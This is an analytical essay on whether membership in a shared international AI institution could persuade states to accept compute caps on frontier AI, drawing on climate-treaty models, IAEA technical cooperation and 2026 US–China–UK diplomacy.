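# Would a shared international AI institution persuade states to accept limits on frontier AI?

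## A shared AI institution as a reason to accept limits

A shared AI institution is a body run by several states that offers its members training, research access or joint facilities in artificial intelligence. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI risk would reward states with membership if they accept restrictions on developing the most capable systems. No government has yet proposed this exchange to another. Whether it would work depends on how much the states whose restraint matters would value membership, and on what they could have without it.

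Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run these systems. Limits are binding restrictions that a state accepts on developing frontier AI. The usual candidate is a cap on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set number of these operations. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can count them and suppliers can withhold them. The thresholds in the proposals it compares range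 from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Accepting a cap is a much larger concession for a state than accepting some of these thresholds, because a cap forbids the training run altogether, while they would only trigger an audit, after which the developer may carry on.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap. For this reason, several proposals have the parties revise the cap regularly, in one case at least once a year. A government that signs is therefore accepting a restriction that others may later tighten, in exchange for a benefit whose terms it knows when it signs.

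One reason to offer states a reward for accepting limits is that their other reasons to comply may be weak. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that no signatory will be technically able to switch off another's training runs, and concludes that the great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Membership of a useful institution would give them something more tangible to lose than reputation.

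### What a member would receive

Training means teaching people. A ministry would send officials on courses and secondments, and get them back able to test a model before a hospital or tax office buys it, or to judge whether a domestic data centre falls under the agreement. A university would receive doctoral fellowships, visiting lecturers and teaching material. This is probably the cheapest thing the institution could supply. It is also the hardest to take back, since an engineer stays trained after her government has left the agreement. (She may also stay abroad, in which case her government has gained rather little.)

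Research access means permission to use advanced models, datasets and safety test results that belong to someone else. A university group would get accounts on a leading model at little or no cost, and perhaps the right to study the model's internal workings, which ordinary customers do not get. A ministry would receive test reports and early warning of newly discovered faults. The owner can close an account overnight, so access suits a bargain in which a state must lose the benefit if it stops complying.

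Joint facilities are laboratories and data centres that the members own and staff in common. The standard comparison is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) cites it as a model for pooling compute. A university would apply for machine time and post staff to the site. A ministry would get a seat on the governing council and a chance of construction and supply contracts, and one member would host the site. Joint facilities would also provide most of the prestige that a shared institution can offer. Some proposals would go further and let only a joint laboratory train models above a certain threshold. Membership would then give states a part in the work they had given up at home.

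Clare and colleagues group training programmes and subsidised compute together as resources for developing AI, which makes sense in a survey of ways to spread AI's benefits. In a bargain over limits, negotiators need to separate the two, because subsidised compute adds a great deal to a state's ability to build frontier systems, while a course for regulators adds almost nothing.

### Cash, compute quotas and revenue shares

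An inducement is a benefit that a state gets in return for accepting limits it would otherwise refuse. A place in a shared institution is one inducement, and three alternatives are cash, a compute quota and a revenue share. Cash is a grant that a government may spend freely or put towards the costs the limits impose. A compute quota is a guaranteed allotment of chips or data-centre time for a member state. A revenue share is a fixed claim on part of the profits or tax receipts that AI produces. Clare and colleagues mention several revenue-sharing schemes, including company pledges to give away profits above a threshold and an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

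A compute quota resembles machine time at a joint facility, except that the state chooses its own projects instead of leaving the choice to a committee of members. A quota is also in tension with a cap on compute, because it rewards states with the same input that the agreement restricts. The two are compatible in principle, since the cap applies to a single training run and a ministry could use its whole allotment on thousands of small ones, but someone would have to check that it did. Clare and colleagues warn more generally that sharing development resources could spread powerful technology with both military and civilian uses.

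Giving states a share of the proceeds from AI avoids the problem only until they spend the money on chips. Clare and colleagues consider such a share the most flexible form of benefit for recipients, but hard to set up, and they think it may do nothing for a government that objects to having no part in developing AI. If states receive the share in exchange for accepting limits, limits that slow frontier development may also shrink the profits that fund it.

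### Whose restraint matters, and who wants training

The United States and China lead frontier development. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A second group of states could build or host frontier systems if they chose to, because they have money, electricity and some engineers, and could buy the chips or attract a company that owns them. Britain, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates are plausible examples, though there is no agreed list. The remaining governments, a majority of the world's, cannot build or host such systems soon.

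Potential hosts deserve more attention than their present output suggests, because they could catch up quickly. Finke considers a case where a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take twelve. Finke therefore recommends letting signatories withdraw at four months' notice, to give them time to stay ahead of the newcomer. One such state might be enough to make an agreement among all the others collapse.

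The danger comes from the places where developers train these systems, so reducing it depends almost entirely on restraint by leading states and potential hosts. A promise from a government with no large data centre, and no prospect of one, changes very little in the short run, because that government could not have done what it promises not to do. The promise still has some value, since a company that faces a cap at home may look for a host abroad, and Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join.

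The United States and China would gain little from training courses, because their laboratories already employ the people who would teach them. For a government with only a handful of specialists, twenty more might determine whether it can regulate AI at all. Training is the cheapest benefit to provide, but it is worth most to the states whose limits would reduce the risk least. This mismatch is the main difficulty with using a shared institution to persuade states to accept limits.

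A potential host might well value a share in a joint laboratory, but it would be giving up its own programme for a place in an organisation that stronger states may dominate. Clare and colleagues also warn that some arrangements could create dependencies which leading AI states then use to influence the recipients. A government with these concerns will regard the laboratory as a lesser substitute for the capability it is asked to forgo.

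China presents a different problem. Beijing would presumably value American chips and models far more than any course, but Washington is restricting those chips, and supplying them would be power-sharing because it would change the balance of power between the two states as well as dividing the gains. It is also unclear whether China would accept them on American terms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while trying to develop their own chips. If Bessent is right about the cause, even an offer of compute may not persuade a country that has decided to stop depending on American suppliers.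 However, Bessent is not a neutral source, and low demand for a second-tier chip is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer of a first-tier one.

Poorer states also have alternatives. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes China as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A state has no reason to sign a treaty to get a model it can download for free, so the institution would have to provide something better than the market does.

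### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international agreement in force binds a state to limits on frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues observed in 2025 that many of the existing initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. By then, governments had already discussed the subject at summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The American, Chinese and British leaders have all discussed it since September 2026, but have not yet produced anything beyond voluntary commitments or broad principles.

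American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September. Roytburg reported that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. When Trump and President Xi met in Washington on 24 September, they formalized the dialogue, whose stated purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. By November, the plan for the talks also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

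Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which gives the state news agency Xinhua's account, does not mention this agreement. It reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and that Trump proposed more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Neither account mentions any limit on the size of the AI systems either country may train. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reports that Bessent still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

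Analysts told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to them in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The restraint so far has come from companies. ABC News reported that the heads of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in September that they were slowing their work. These slowdowns are voluntary, so the companies can end them.

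Britain has the most ambitious current plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the forum of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain takes over its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. None of the four would cap training. The government's own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has given some reason to go further. It has said that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more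 powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham also offered other countries the capabilities and expertise of the AI Security Institute. This is the closest current diplomacy comes to the training that a shared institution would provide. But the British offer, as announced, has no conditions, so a government could accept the help and refuse the Compact. Clare and colleagues list conditional benefits among the options, with access going to states that adopt common safety standards.

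*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that the British effort needs American and Chinese support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before then.

### Why the evidence comes from earlier bargains

No one has yet offered states a shared AI institution in return for limits on frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. Asking officials would produce weak evidence, because a government that wants free training has good reason to say that training would persuade it, and one that hopes for chips may call the same offer an insult. What governments did when they faced a comparable choice about another technology is better evidence.

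Seven past bargains are similar enough to be useful comparisons. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members technical help, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology. After the Soviet collapse, Russia gained a place in the International Space Station and a science centre in Moscow for former weapons researchers. Iran negotiated over turning its Fordow enrichment site into a research centre. The ozone treaty paid poorer countries in cash, and the law on seabed mining promised them revenue, training and a part in a common company. This mixture of arms control and environmental law suits the subject. Finke argues that AI combines the extreme danger of nuclear and biological weapons with a difficulty of environmental rules, which is that accepting them means forgoing economic gains.

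The same questions apply to each case. What did one side offer, and how much of it did it deliver? What did it ask for in return, and had the other state already decided to give that up? What other incentives or pressures were present, such as money, a security guarantee, a threat of sanctions or a rival supplier? If a training centre came with a large payment and the lifting of an embargo, the signature cannot be attributed to the centre. What did the state do differently after signing? It may have carried on as before, or given up a programme that was failing anyway. The most informative cases are those in which a government changed course after receiving the offer, and those in which it refused a generous one.

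## When an offer can change a government's decision

A government deciding whether to accept limits weighs what it would gain by joining against what it would give up. If it could measure everything on one scale, it would join when

qE + P + D − K > 0

E is the value of the excludable benefits, such as machine time at a joint laboratory, which the institution can withhold from states that do not join or do not comply. The probability that it delivers them is q. P is the prestige of membership. D is how much the state reduces its own risk by joining, and K is the value of what it loses by accepting the limits, including any income and military advantage.

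D covers only what changes because this state joins. Its own dangerous projects stop, and perhaps a rival that would otherwise have refused also signs. It is easy to overestimate D by counting limits that other states have already accepted. Those limits make the government safer whether or not it signs, so they give it no reason to sign.

E is also smaller than the full value of the course or laboratory, because it excludes the value of what the state could get without joining (its outside option), whether from the market, a rival supplier or its own programme. If a free open-source model does nine-tenths of what the institution's model would do, only the remaining tenth counts towards E.

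*Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) cites two economic models of environmental treaties that represent prestige as a loss of reputation for countries that stay out. It also reports that some environmental protocols provide for transfers but have a large backlog of payments, which is a reason to keep q well below 1.

### Three invented states

The table applies the test to three invented states, with q at 0.5 and P at 2 for each. The numbers only illustrate how the test works. Nobody has measured these quantities, and officials within a real government would disagree about most of them.

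| Invented state | K | D | E | qE + P + D − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 500 | 200 | 5 | −295.5 |
| Middle power | 20 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| State with no frontier programme | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | +6.5 |

The frontier developer falls about 295 short, and making delivery certain would barely help. With q at 0.5, the institution would have to offer benefits worth nearly 600 instead of 5. A larger D could matter far more. Suppose the developer's main rival will sign only if the developer does, and that this raises D from 200 to 500. Risk reduction then exactly balances cost, and the 4.5 from the institution and its prestige is enough to make the developer sign. Membership would be decisive in a narrow sense, but only because the rival's restraint had already added 300.

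The middle power falls only 2 short of joining. It would join if q rose above two-thirds, and at 0.8 it would come out 1.6 ahead. The institution could achieve this without making the offer more generous, by convincing the government that the laboratory will open and that the country's scientists will get their hours. But if another supplier offers services worth 7 with no conditions, E falls from 12 to 5, and the middle power stays out even when delivery is certain.

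Early delivery raises q but creates a different problem, because the government can repeat the calculation after joining. Suppose q is 0.8 and the institution delivers a third of its benefits at once, as training that it cannot take back, before the limits put the country at any disadvantage. The remaining benefits are worth 8, so staying is now worth −1.6 and the middle power would do better to leave.

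The state with no frontier programme joins easily, but its restraint changes little, so the number of members is a poor measure of success.

Now suppose that scientists from every country can use the institution on the same terms. E is then zero for all three states. The frontier developer falls 298 short of joining and the middle power 8 short, and raising q doesn't help because q multiplies E. The state with no programme still joins, by a margin of 1.5, but only because of prestige. If membership in an open institution carries no prestige, that state stays out too.

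### The dilemma of exclusion

Access to AI safety research will persuade a government to accept burdensome limits only if that government believes the institution would otherwise withhold the research. This threat may be hard to believe, because the members have reasons to share the research with non-members. Science generally benefits when more groups can check a result and build on it. A dangerous system in a non-member state may also endanger the members, so they would want that state to have the best available tests for dangerous behaviour.

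*Luring others into climate action* reports an experiment that measured both sides of this trade-off. Participants who moved early could commit part of their investment to a clean but less profitable project, and avoiding a catastrophe also required some effort from those who moved later. The researchers varied how far the gains from the early investments spread to the later movers. A sizeable group of early investors was more likely to form when it kept the gains for itself. According to a summary of the paper, this means that 40% fewer countries would be expected to sign a climate treaty that shares its innovations with outsiders. However, the sharing would lead outsiders to adopt the clean technology later, and all countries would be better off if that technology brought modest returns.

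The later benefit applies only partly to AI. Adopting clean technology cuts a country's emissions, which is the treaty's purpose. But a country can adopt a shared safety test without agreeing to cap its training runs, and the test may make it more confident about starting a larger one.

An institution could soften the dilemma by publishing its safety findings and reserving limited resources, such as computing time and places on courses, for members. Members lose whatever share of these resources goes to outsiders, so a threat to withhold them is credible. A threat to withhold knowledge is less credible, because members lose almost nothing by sharing it and may be hurt by refusing.

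### Linking research to climate treaties

Economists have modelled races between AI developers, but they have studied offers of research in exchange for restraint mainly in climate treaties. A stable climate is a public good, which every country enjoys even if it did nothing to protect it, so countries have an incentive to free-ride by letting others bear the cost. *Beyond Kyoto* (Carraro, 1998) gives an example with six identical countries, each of which either signs a single agreement or stays outside it.

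| Countries that sign | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 12.5 | – |

When all six countries sign, each gets 12.5, but a country that leaves gets 20 if the other five keep cutting emissions. Even in a group of four, a member gets 4.5 and could get 6 by leaving. In a group of three, a member gets the same whether it stays or leaves. Carraro assumes it stays, so the agreement settles at three members. The six countries then get 24 in total, compared with 75 under full cooperation.

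Based on the same table, all six countries would stay only if each had a further benefit worth at least 7.5 that it would lose by leaving. If members thought they had only an even chance of receiving that benefit, it would have to be worth 15.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed shared research as a further benefit for countries that join an environmental agreement. In their model, the environmental agreement would benefit every participant but is unstable, because each does better by leaving. Linking it to a research and development agreement that is beneficial and stable on its own, which economists call issue linkage, stabilises it because a country that abandons its emission cuts also loses the shared research. In a later survey, *International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997)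 added the condition that little of the new technology should spread to countries that have not signed.

Cooperative research lets members' firms produce more cheaply than foreign competitors, but this advantage shrinks as more countries join. Carraro and Siniscalco show that members may therefore prefer to turn away countries that are willing to sign. An AI institution promoted as a source of commercial advantage could end up excluding states whose restraint it needed.

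Countries might also decline to link the issues. In the model in Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2003), identical countries vote on linkage before negotiating, and the vote must be unanimous. When linkage enlarges the environmental agreement, the linked group is still never larger than the group that would have cooperated on research alone. Some research partners may drop out rather than accept the environmental obligations. In the most common case, countries vote for linkage only if they gain more from the larger environmental group than they lose from the smaller research group. A science ministry could reasonably oppose adding AI limits to a joint laboratory on these grounds, even if it had no objection to the limits themselves.

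### Bringing the United States back to Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries, and President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in March 2001. *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002) tested whether an offer of joint research could reverse that decision. Its model divides the world into six regions: the United States, the European Union, Japan, the former Soviet Union, China and everyone else. In the model, research raises economic output and lowers emissions per unit of output. The EU, Japan and the former Soviet Union keep their Kyoto targets and offer the United States a package in which it can either share in their joint research and meet its own target, or do neither.

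The strength of the offer depends on the parameter β, which sets how much extra knowledge members of the research group gain from one another. Buchner and colleagues tried six values between 0.1 and 1.5. At 0.66 and above, the United States did better under the package than under the status quo, although at 0.66 it gained less than 0.1 per cent of total discounted consumption. It also did better by staying in the package than by leaving and losing the research. But it would have done better still by sharing the research and ignoring the emission target, so the result depended on whether the other three would actually exclude it for doing that.

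Excluding the United States would mostly not have been worthwhile for its partners. For the period to 2010, exclusion was worthwhile for all three partners at a β of 0.66, but not at 1.0 or 1.5. For the period to 2050, the EU lost by excluding the United States at every value. The partners' payoffs under exclusion go up and down as β rises, so the exception at 0.66 deserves little weight. Buchner and colleagues explain that the partners gained more from technological cooperation than the United States did, and more than they gained from the climate benefits. They therefore preferred to keep access to American research, even without American emissions cuts, rather than have neither.

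Linkage did poorly even though the model's assumptions favoured it. Buchner and colleagues ruled out international trading in emission permits, since countries that can buy permits have less need of new technology. This is only one model with rough parameters, and they ask readers to treat the results cautiously. But the reason linkage failed seems to apply to AI. The United States and China have much of the expertise that other states would want from a joint laboratory, and both governments know that shutting either of them out would greatly harm the remaining members.

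Buchner and colleagues also modelled research cooperation with no emission targets. When the four industrialised regions cooperated, global emissions were about 13% higher in 2010 than under the existing arrangement, and almost 50% higher in 2050. Part of the increase came from removing three regions' binding targets. The rest came from economic growth, because the research raised output by more than it reduced emissions per unit of output. A shared AI institution that set no limits on AI development could have a similar effect if its research helped members build more capable systems faster than it made those systems safer.

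Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, had already questioned whether such a threat was credible. In their model, a country that leaves the coalition loses access to the other members' technology for cutting emissions, but it can retaliate by withholding its own. Because that retaliation hurts the coalition, the coalition does better not to carry out the threat once a country has left. Exclusion hurts the coalition less when the departing country is small. Tol and colleagues conclude that linking access to technology with membership helps only if exclusion is automatic.

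Even then the effect was slight. The gains from free-riding were about a thousand times the cost of exclusion in the base case, and about thirty times in the most favourable case without side benefits. Including side benefits of cutting emissions, such as cleaner air, raised the cost of exclusion to at most 57% of the gains, and reaching that figure required values that Tol and colleagues considered unrealistic.

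In *Back to Kyoto?*, exclusion would have been enough to keep the United States in the agreement if the partners had carried it out, but in the earlier model it deters almost nobody. The difference is probably due to the kind of research on offer. In *Back to Kyoto?*, the shared knowledge makes the whole economy more productive. In the earlier model it mainly makes emission cuts cheaper, and Tol and colleagues point out that a country indifferent to climate change will be just as indifferent to carbon-saving technology. For the same reason, AI safety research is a weak inducement for a government that doubts AI is dangerous. A medical model that its hospitals could use would be a stronger one. The most attractive research may be the kind that makes AI more capable in general, but that is also the most awkward kind to share under an agreement to limit AI.

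An AI treaty could suspend a state's access as soon as inspectors report a breach, without a vote of the members. The treaty would also have to bind companies. Tol and colleagues note that companies, not governments, hold the patents on carbon-saving technology, and that others routinely pirate the technology. Private developers likewise own most leading AI models, so they would have to close paying customers' accounts when those customers' governments broke the treaty.

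### Paying states that threaten to stay out

A common objection to inducements is that they reward states for threatening to stay out. In *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, Hoel and Schneider (1997) start with a case where some countries have committed to cutting emissions and pay the others to cut theirs. Taken by itself, such a deal could benefit everyone, but a country that expects to be paid while it remains uncommitted has less reason to commit. In AI, a middle power might announce a frontier programme it had no serious intention of building, so that others would pay it to abandon the plan.

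Russia's conduct after the American withdrawal shows how valuable a threat to stay out can be. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if countries responsible for at least 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Without the United States, Russia's participation became crucial. Buchner and colleagues report that Russia won considerable concessions at the Marrakech conference, which weakened the treaty's effect on emissions. They also warn that when payments are at stake, negotiators have reasons to misstate their positions, with the recipient exaggerating its losses and the payer playing down its gains.

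The effect of payments depends a good deal on who gets paid and when. Hoel and Schneider worry about the case in which a country earns its payment by staying outside the agreement. A shared institution would give its benefits only to members, as the ozone treaty's fund for poorer countries does. Publishing the same terms for everyone in advance would also leave states less to gain by holding out for a better offer. *Financial Transfers*, a game-theoretic study of climate agreements, finds that the scope for cooperation is widest, and the payments are smallest, when the countries that benefit most from cooperation can commit in advance to paying the others for results.

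That reply assumes that the payers can commit themselves. Carraro and Siniscalco accept that transfers to outsiders enlarge an agreement only when the countries paying are already committed to cooperating. Finus objects that this assumption makes the result almost trivial, and that such a commitment does not fit the idea of a treaty held together by self-interest alone. In practice, the payers would be tempted to improve their offer whenever an important state refused. If they did, the next state would have a reason to refuse too.

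Payment by results also shifts the risk to the recipient, which accepts the limits first and has to trust that the benefits will follow. For the invented middle power, that risk could bring q back below two-thirds. *Financial Transfers* considers paying a country after it has committed its investments but before its emissions fall. This arrangement also gives the widest scope for cooperation, though the payments may be larger. An AI agreement could similarly release the first machine time once a state had opened its data centres to inspectors, and the rest year by year while the inspections continued.

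## Training and equipment from the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, offered technical help in return for restraint. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire one and opens its nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna affiliated to the United Nations. In exchange, Article IV affirms these states' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits other parties to help them with it if they can.

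Article IV does not set an amount or name a donor. The agency's help was also not reserved for parties to the treaty. The agency was eleven years older than the treaty, and any of its members can apply for help, including a state that has refused to sign the treaty. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* cites a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office on some countries that could not receive nuclear aid directly from the United States because they were outside the treaty or had links with terrorism. These countries often received aid through the agency's programme, to which the United States is the largest donor.

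### From application to delivery

The agency calls this help technical cooperation. A government that wants a project sends a proposal through its representatives in Vienna. The proposal includes a work plan, a timetable and the sum or equipment requested. It must also explain why a nuclear technique is the best way to reach the goal, and whether the country can carry out the work safely. Agency staff return the proposal with comments, usually more than once, and then make a recommendation to the Board of Governors, which decides. The states with the most advanced nuclear industries, globally or in their region, hold designated seats on the 35-member board and mostly keep them. The other members are elected for two-year terms.

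The agency may provide a machine, a visiting expert, a course, a fellowship or a visit to a foreign laboratory. Recipients can include hospitals, universities and power-plant operators. Much of the work does not involve reactors. *Agenda item 3* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, describes a workshop near Sydney in March 2026 where water specialists from Pacific island states learned to trace groundwater by its isotopes. According to the EU (2026), the largest areas of spending in 2025 were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security.

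In 2010 the programme had 890 projects, $114 million, and 1,838 fellowships and scientific visits. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the resources available in 2024 at €135.4 million, up from €78.9 million in 2015. That averages less than €800,000 for each of the 177 member states.

Most of the money comes from a voluntary fund. The agency sets a target, which was €96 million for 2024, and suggests each member's share based on the United Nations scale of contributions. The suggested share is 25% for the United States and was 14.7% for China in 2024. Getmansky records China as providing only 2% of the fund between 2004 and 2012. In total, 111 states paid their 2024 share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The programme's clearest conditions are financial. States that don't pay can expect smaller projects, and recipients also pay a participation fee,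 which was about €100,000 for Brazil.

### What developing states wanted from the bargain

Developing states pressed for a larger programme during the 1970s. The treaty had given the agency much more inspection work, and these governments wanted technical help to grow with it. The 1973 oil shock had also made nuclear power more attractive to countries that imported fuel, and suppliers began to tighten export rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

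Developing and developed countries have never quite agreed on what the agency's help is for. Getmansky reports that developing countries regard it as development aid. Developed countries see it as a benefit they provide in exchange for letting the agency concentrate on inspections and safety. This disagreement limits the use of such a programme as an inducement, because a government that believes it is already owed the help will not offer a new concession to get it.

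Funding has been a grievance ever since. Members must pay towards the agency's regular budget, which covers most of the inspections, but they choose whether to pay into the technical cooperation fund. A state that accepts a binding obligation to give up nuclear weapons therefore receives help that depends on the goodwill of donors. In June 2026, the G-77 and China (2026), the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, complained to the agency's board that resources were still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The number of countries receiving help had grown faster than the money and staff to provide it. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) blamed the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards", its term for spending most of the regular budget on inspections.

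Members paid 95% of the target in 2024 and 99.6% in 2025, which is rather good for a voluntary fund. However, the target is negotiated, and total new resources for the programme still fell in 2025. The programme has also become more dependent on extra donations outside the fund, which grew from 15% of the programme's resources in 2015 to 25% in 2024. The G-77 and China object that nobody can plan around such donations.

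Making contributions compulsory might not solve the problem. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes a crisis in the agency's regular budget, to which members must contribute. The United States and China account for 45% of that budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. An AI institution financed mainly by the two leading AI powers would face the same risk, even if its founding treaty required them to pay.

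Training and equipment can fail to reach developing countries for reasons other than money. The G-77 and China complain that some states delay or deny exports of equipment and refuse visas to trainees and experts from these countries. The agency's members could vote for a larger fund, but each state would still control its own visas and export licences.

The other old complaint is that the treaty itself divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. India has refused to sign it on these grounds. More fellowships or a larger technical cooperation fund would not address that objection, because they would leave the unequal rule in place. A middle power would have a similar complaint about an AI agreement that let the United States and China keep systems that it forbade everyone else to build.

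### Who receives the help

Getmansky tested whether politics affects the allocation of assistance, using data on 157 member states between 2004 and 2012. About four-fifths of them received some assistance in a typical year. The median allocation was $346,741 a year in 2009 prices, counting states that received nothing but excluding regional projects.

She looked at whether states received more aid when they had a seat on the board or had the Additional Protocol in force. The protocol is a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites so that they can look for undeclared nuclear material. She also measured how far each country's voting at the UN General Assembly was from that of the United States, on a scale from 0 to 1.

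Joining the board or accepting the protocol did not bring members more aid in general, but it did for states that voted very differently from the United States. A board seat raised the chance of receiving aid by about 10 percentage points for countries at a voting distance of 0.75 or more. The protocol had about the same effect for countries at around 0.95. States that voted similarly to the United States appear to lose aid when they join the board or accept the protocol, but this is probably because many of them are rich countries that do not apply.

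The differences in the amount of aid were less consistent. An elected seat made no clear difference. A designated seat was associated with 77% more aid for a country in a position like South Africa's, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (21% to 159%). Accepting the protocol was associated with 27% more aid for a country in a position like Cuba's (1% to 60%). For the median allocation, 27% is about $94,000 a year, enough to buy a modest piece of laboratory equipment.

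Need mattered too. Poorer recipients got more money, and they were more likely to get projects in health and agriculture.

### Inducement or reward

Getmansky's results fit the theory that donors use aid to obtain concessions from governments that would not otherwise make them, but they fit other explanations equally well. She compared each state's position in one year with its aid in the next. The figures would look the same whether governments accepted the protocol to get the aid or accepted it for their own reasons and the agency then treated them generously.

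A third possibility is that these states applied for more projects. The agency publishes the projects it funds but not the applications it refuses, so Getmansky could not tell a state that was turned down from one that never applied. She argues that this does not affect her findings for states far from the United States, since nothing suggests that they avoid applying. But a government might well apply for more once its diplomats learn how the board works, or once it decides to expand its nuclear industry and accepts stricter inspections as part of the same plan.

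The United Arab Emirates probably did something like this. It received an average of less than $100,000 a year in aid before 2009, $455,700 in 2009, when it signed the protocol, and between about $397,000 and $707,000 a year in later years. Getmansky uses this case to illustrate her finding. But in 2009 the Emirates also signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and ordered power reactors costing billions of dollars, which gave it far better reasons to reassure suppliers than the aid did. The aid was also small for the Emirates, which itself contributed €586,560 to the fund in 2024, roughly what it had been receiving in a year.

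The board results are even harder to read as payment for restraint, because a board seat gives a state influence rather than requiring a concession from it. Syria served on the board in 2005 and 2006. Its aid had been around $500,000 a year, and projects approved during its term raised it to $1,296,000 before it fell to $838,000. Yet in February 2006 Syria, Cuba and Venezuela were the only members to vote against reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. If the aid was meant to win Syria's support on the question that mattered most to Washington, it failed. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor.

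The one clear example of the agency withholding help is from 2006, when it refused Iran's request for safety assistance with a research reactor because of concern about proliferation. Iran kept building the reactor. After agreeing in 2015 to implement the protocol as part of a much larger deal, it asked for technical cooperation to resume. Iran evidently valued the help, but losing it had not been enough to change its plans.

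The agency and many developed countries see technical cooperation as a way to encourage states to accept the protocol, but accepting it is not a condition of receiving aid, and the recipients want to keep it that way. The G-77 and China told the board in June 2026 that technical cooperation should not be subject to "any form of conditionality", which they consider contrary to the agency's founding statute. They added that nuclear security should not be a precondition for projects either. The EU, which speaks for many of the donors, supports the programme's "non-discriminatory nature". An AI institution that began by offering its courses to every member would probably find it hard to start requiring limits in return, since existing recipients would have a vote.

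Daniel Verdier's account of the treaty, as summarised by Getmansky, makes the agency's programme look even less important. Verdier distinguishes states by how much they give up by complying. States with no interest in nuclear weapons give up little and receive only the general benefits of membership, while those with more to give up also receive separate offers from individual governments, such as the supply of reactors and fuel. If Verdier is right, technical cooperation mostly went to states that needed little persuading, and the more reluctant ones bargained over other benefits.

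### Fuel-cycle projects and weapons programmes

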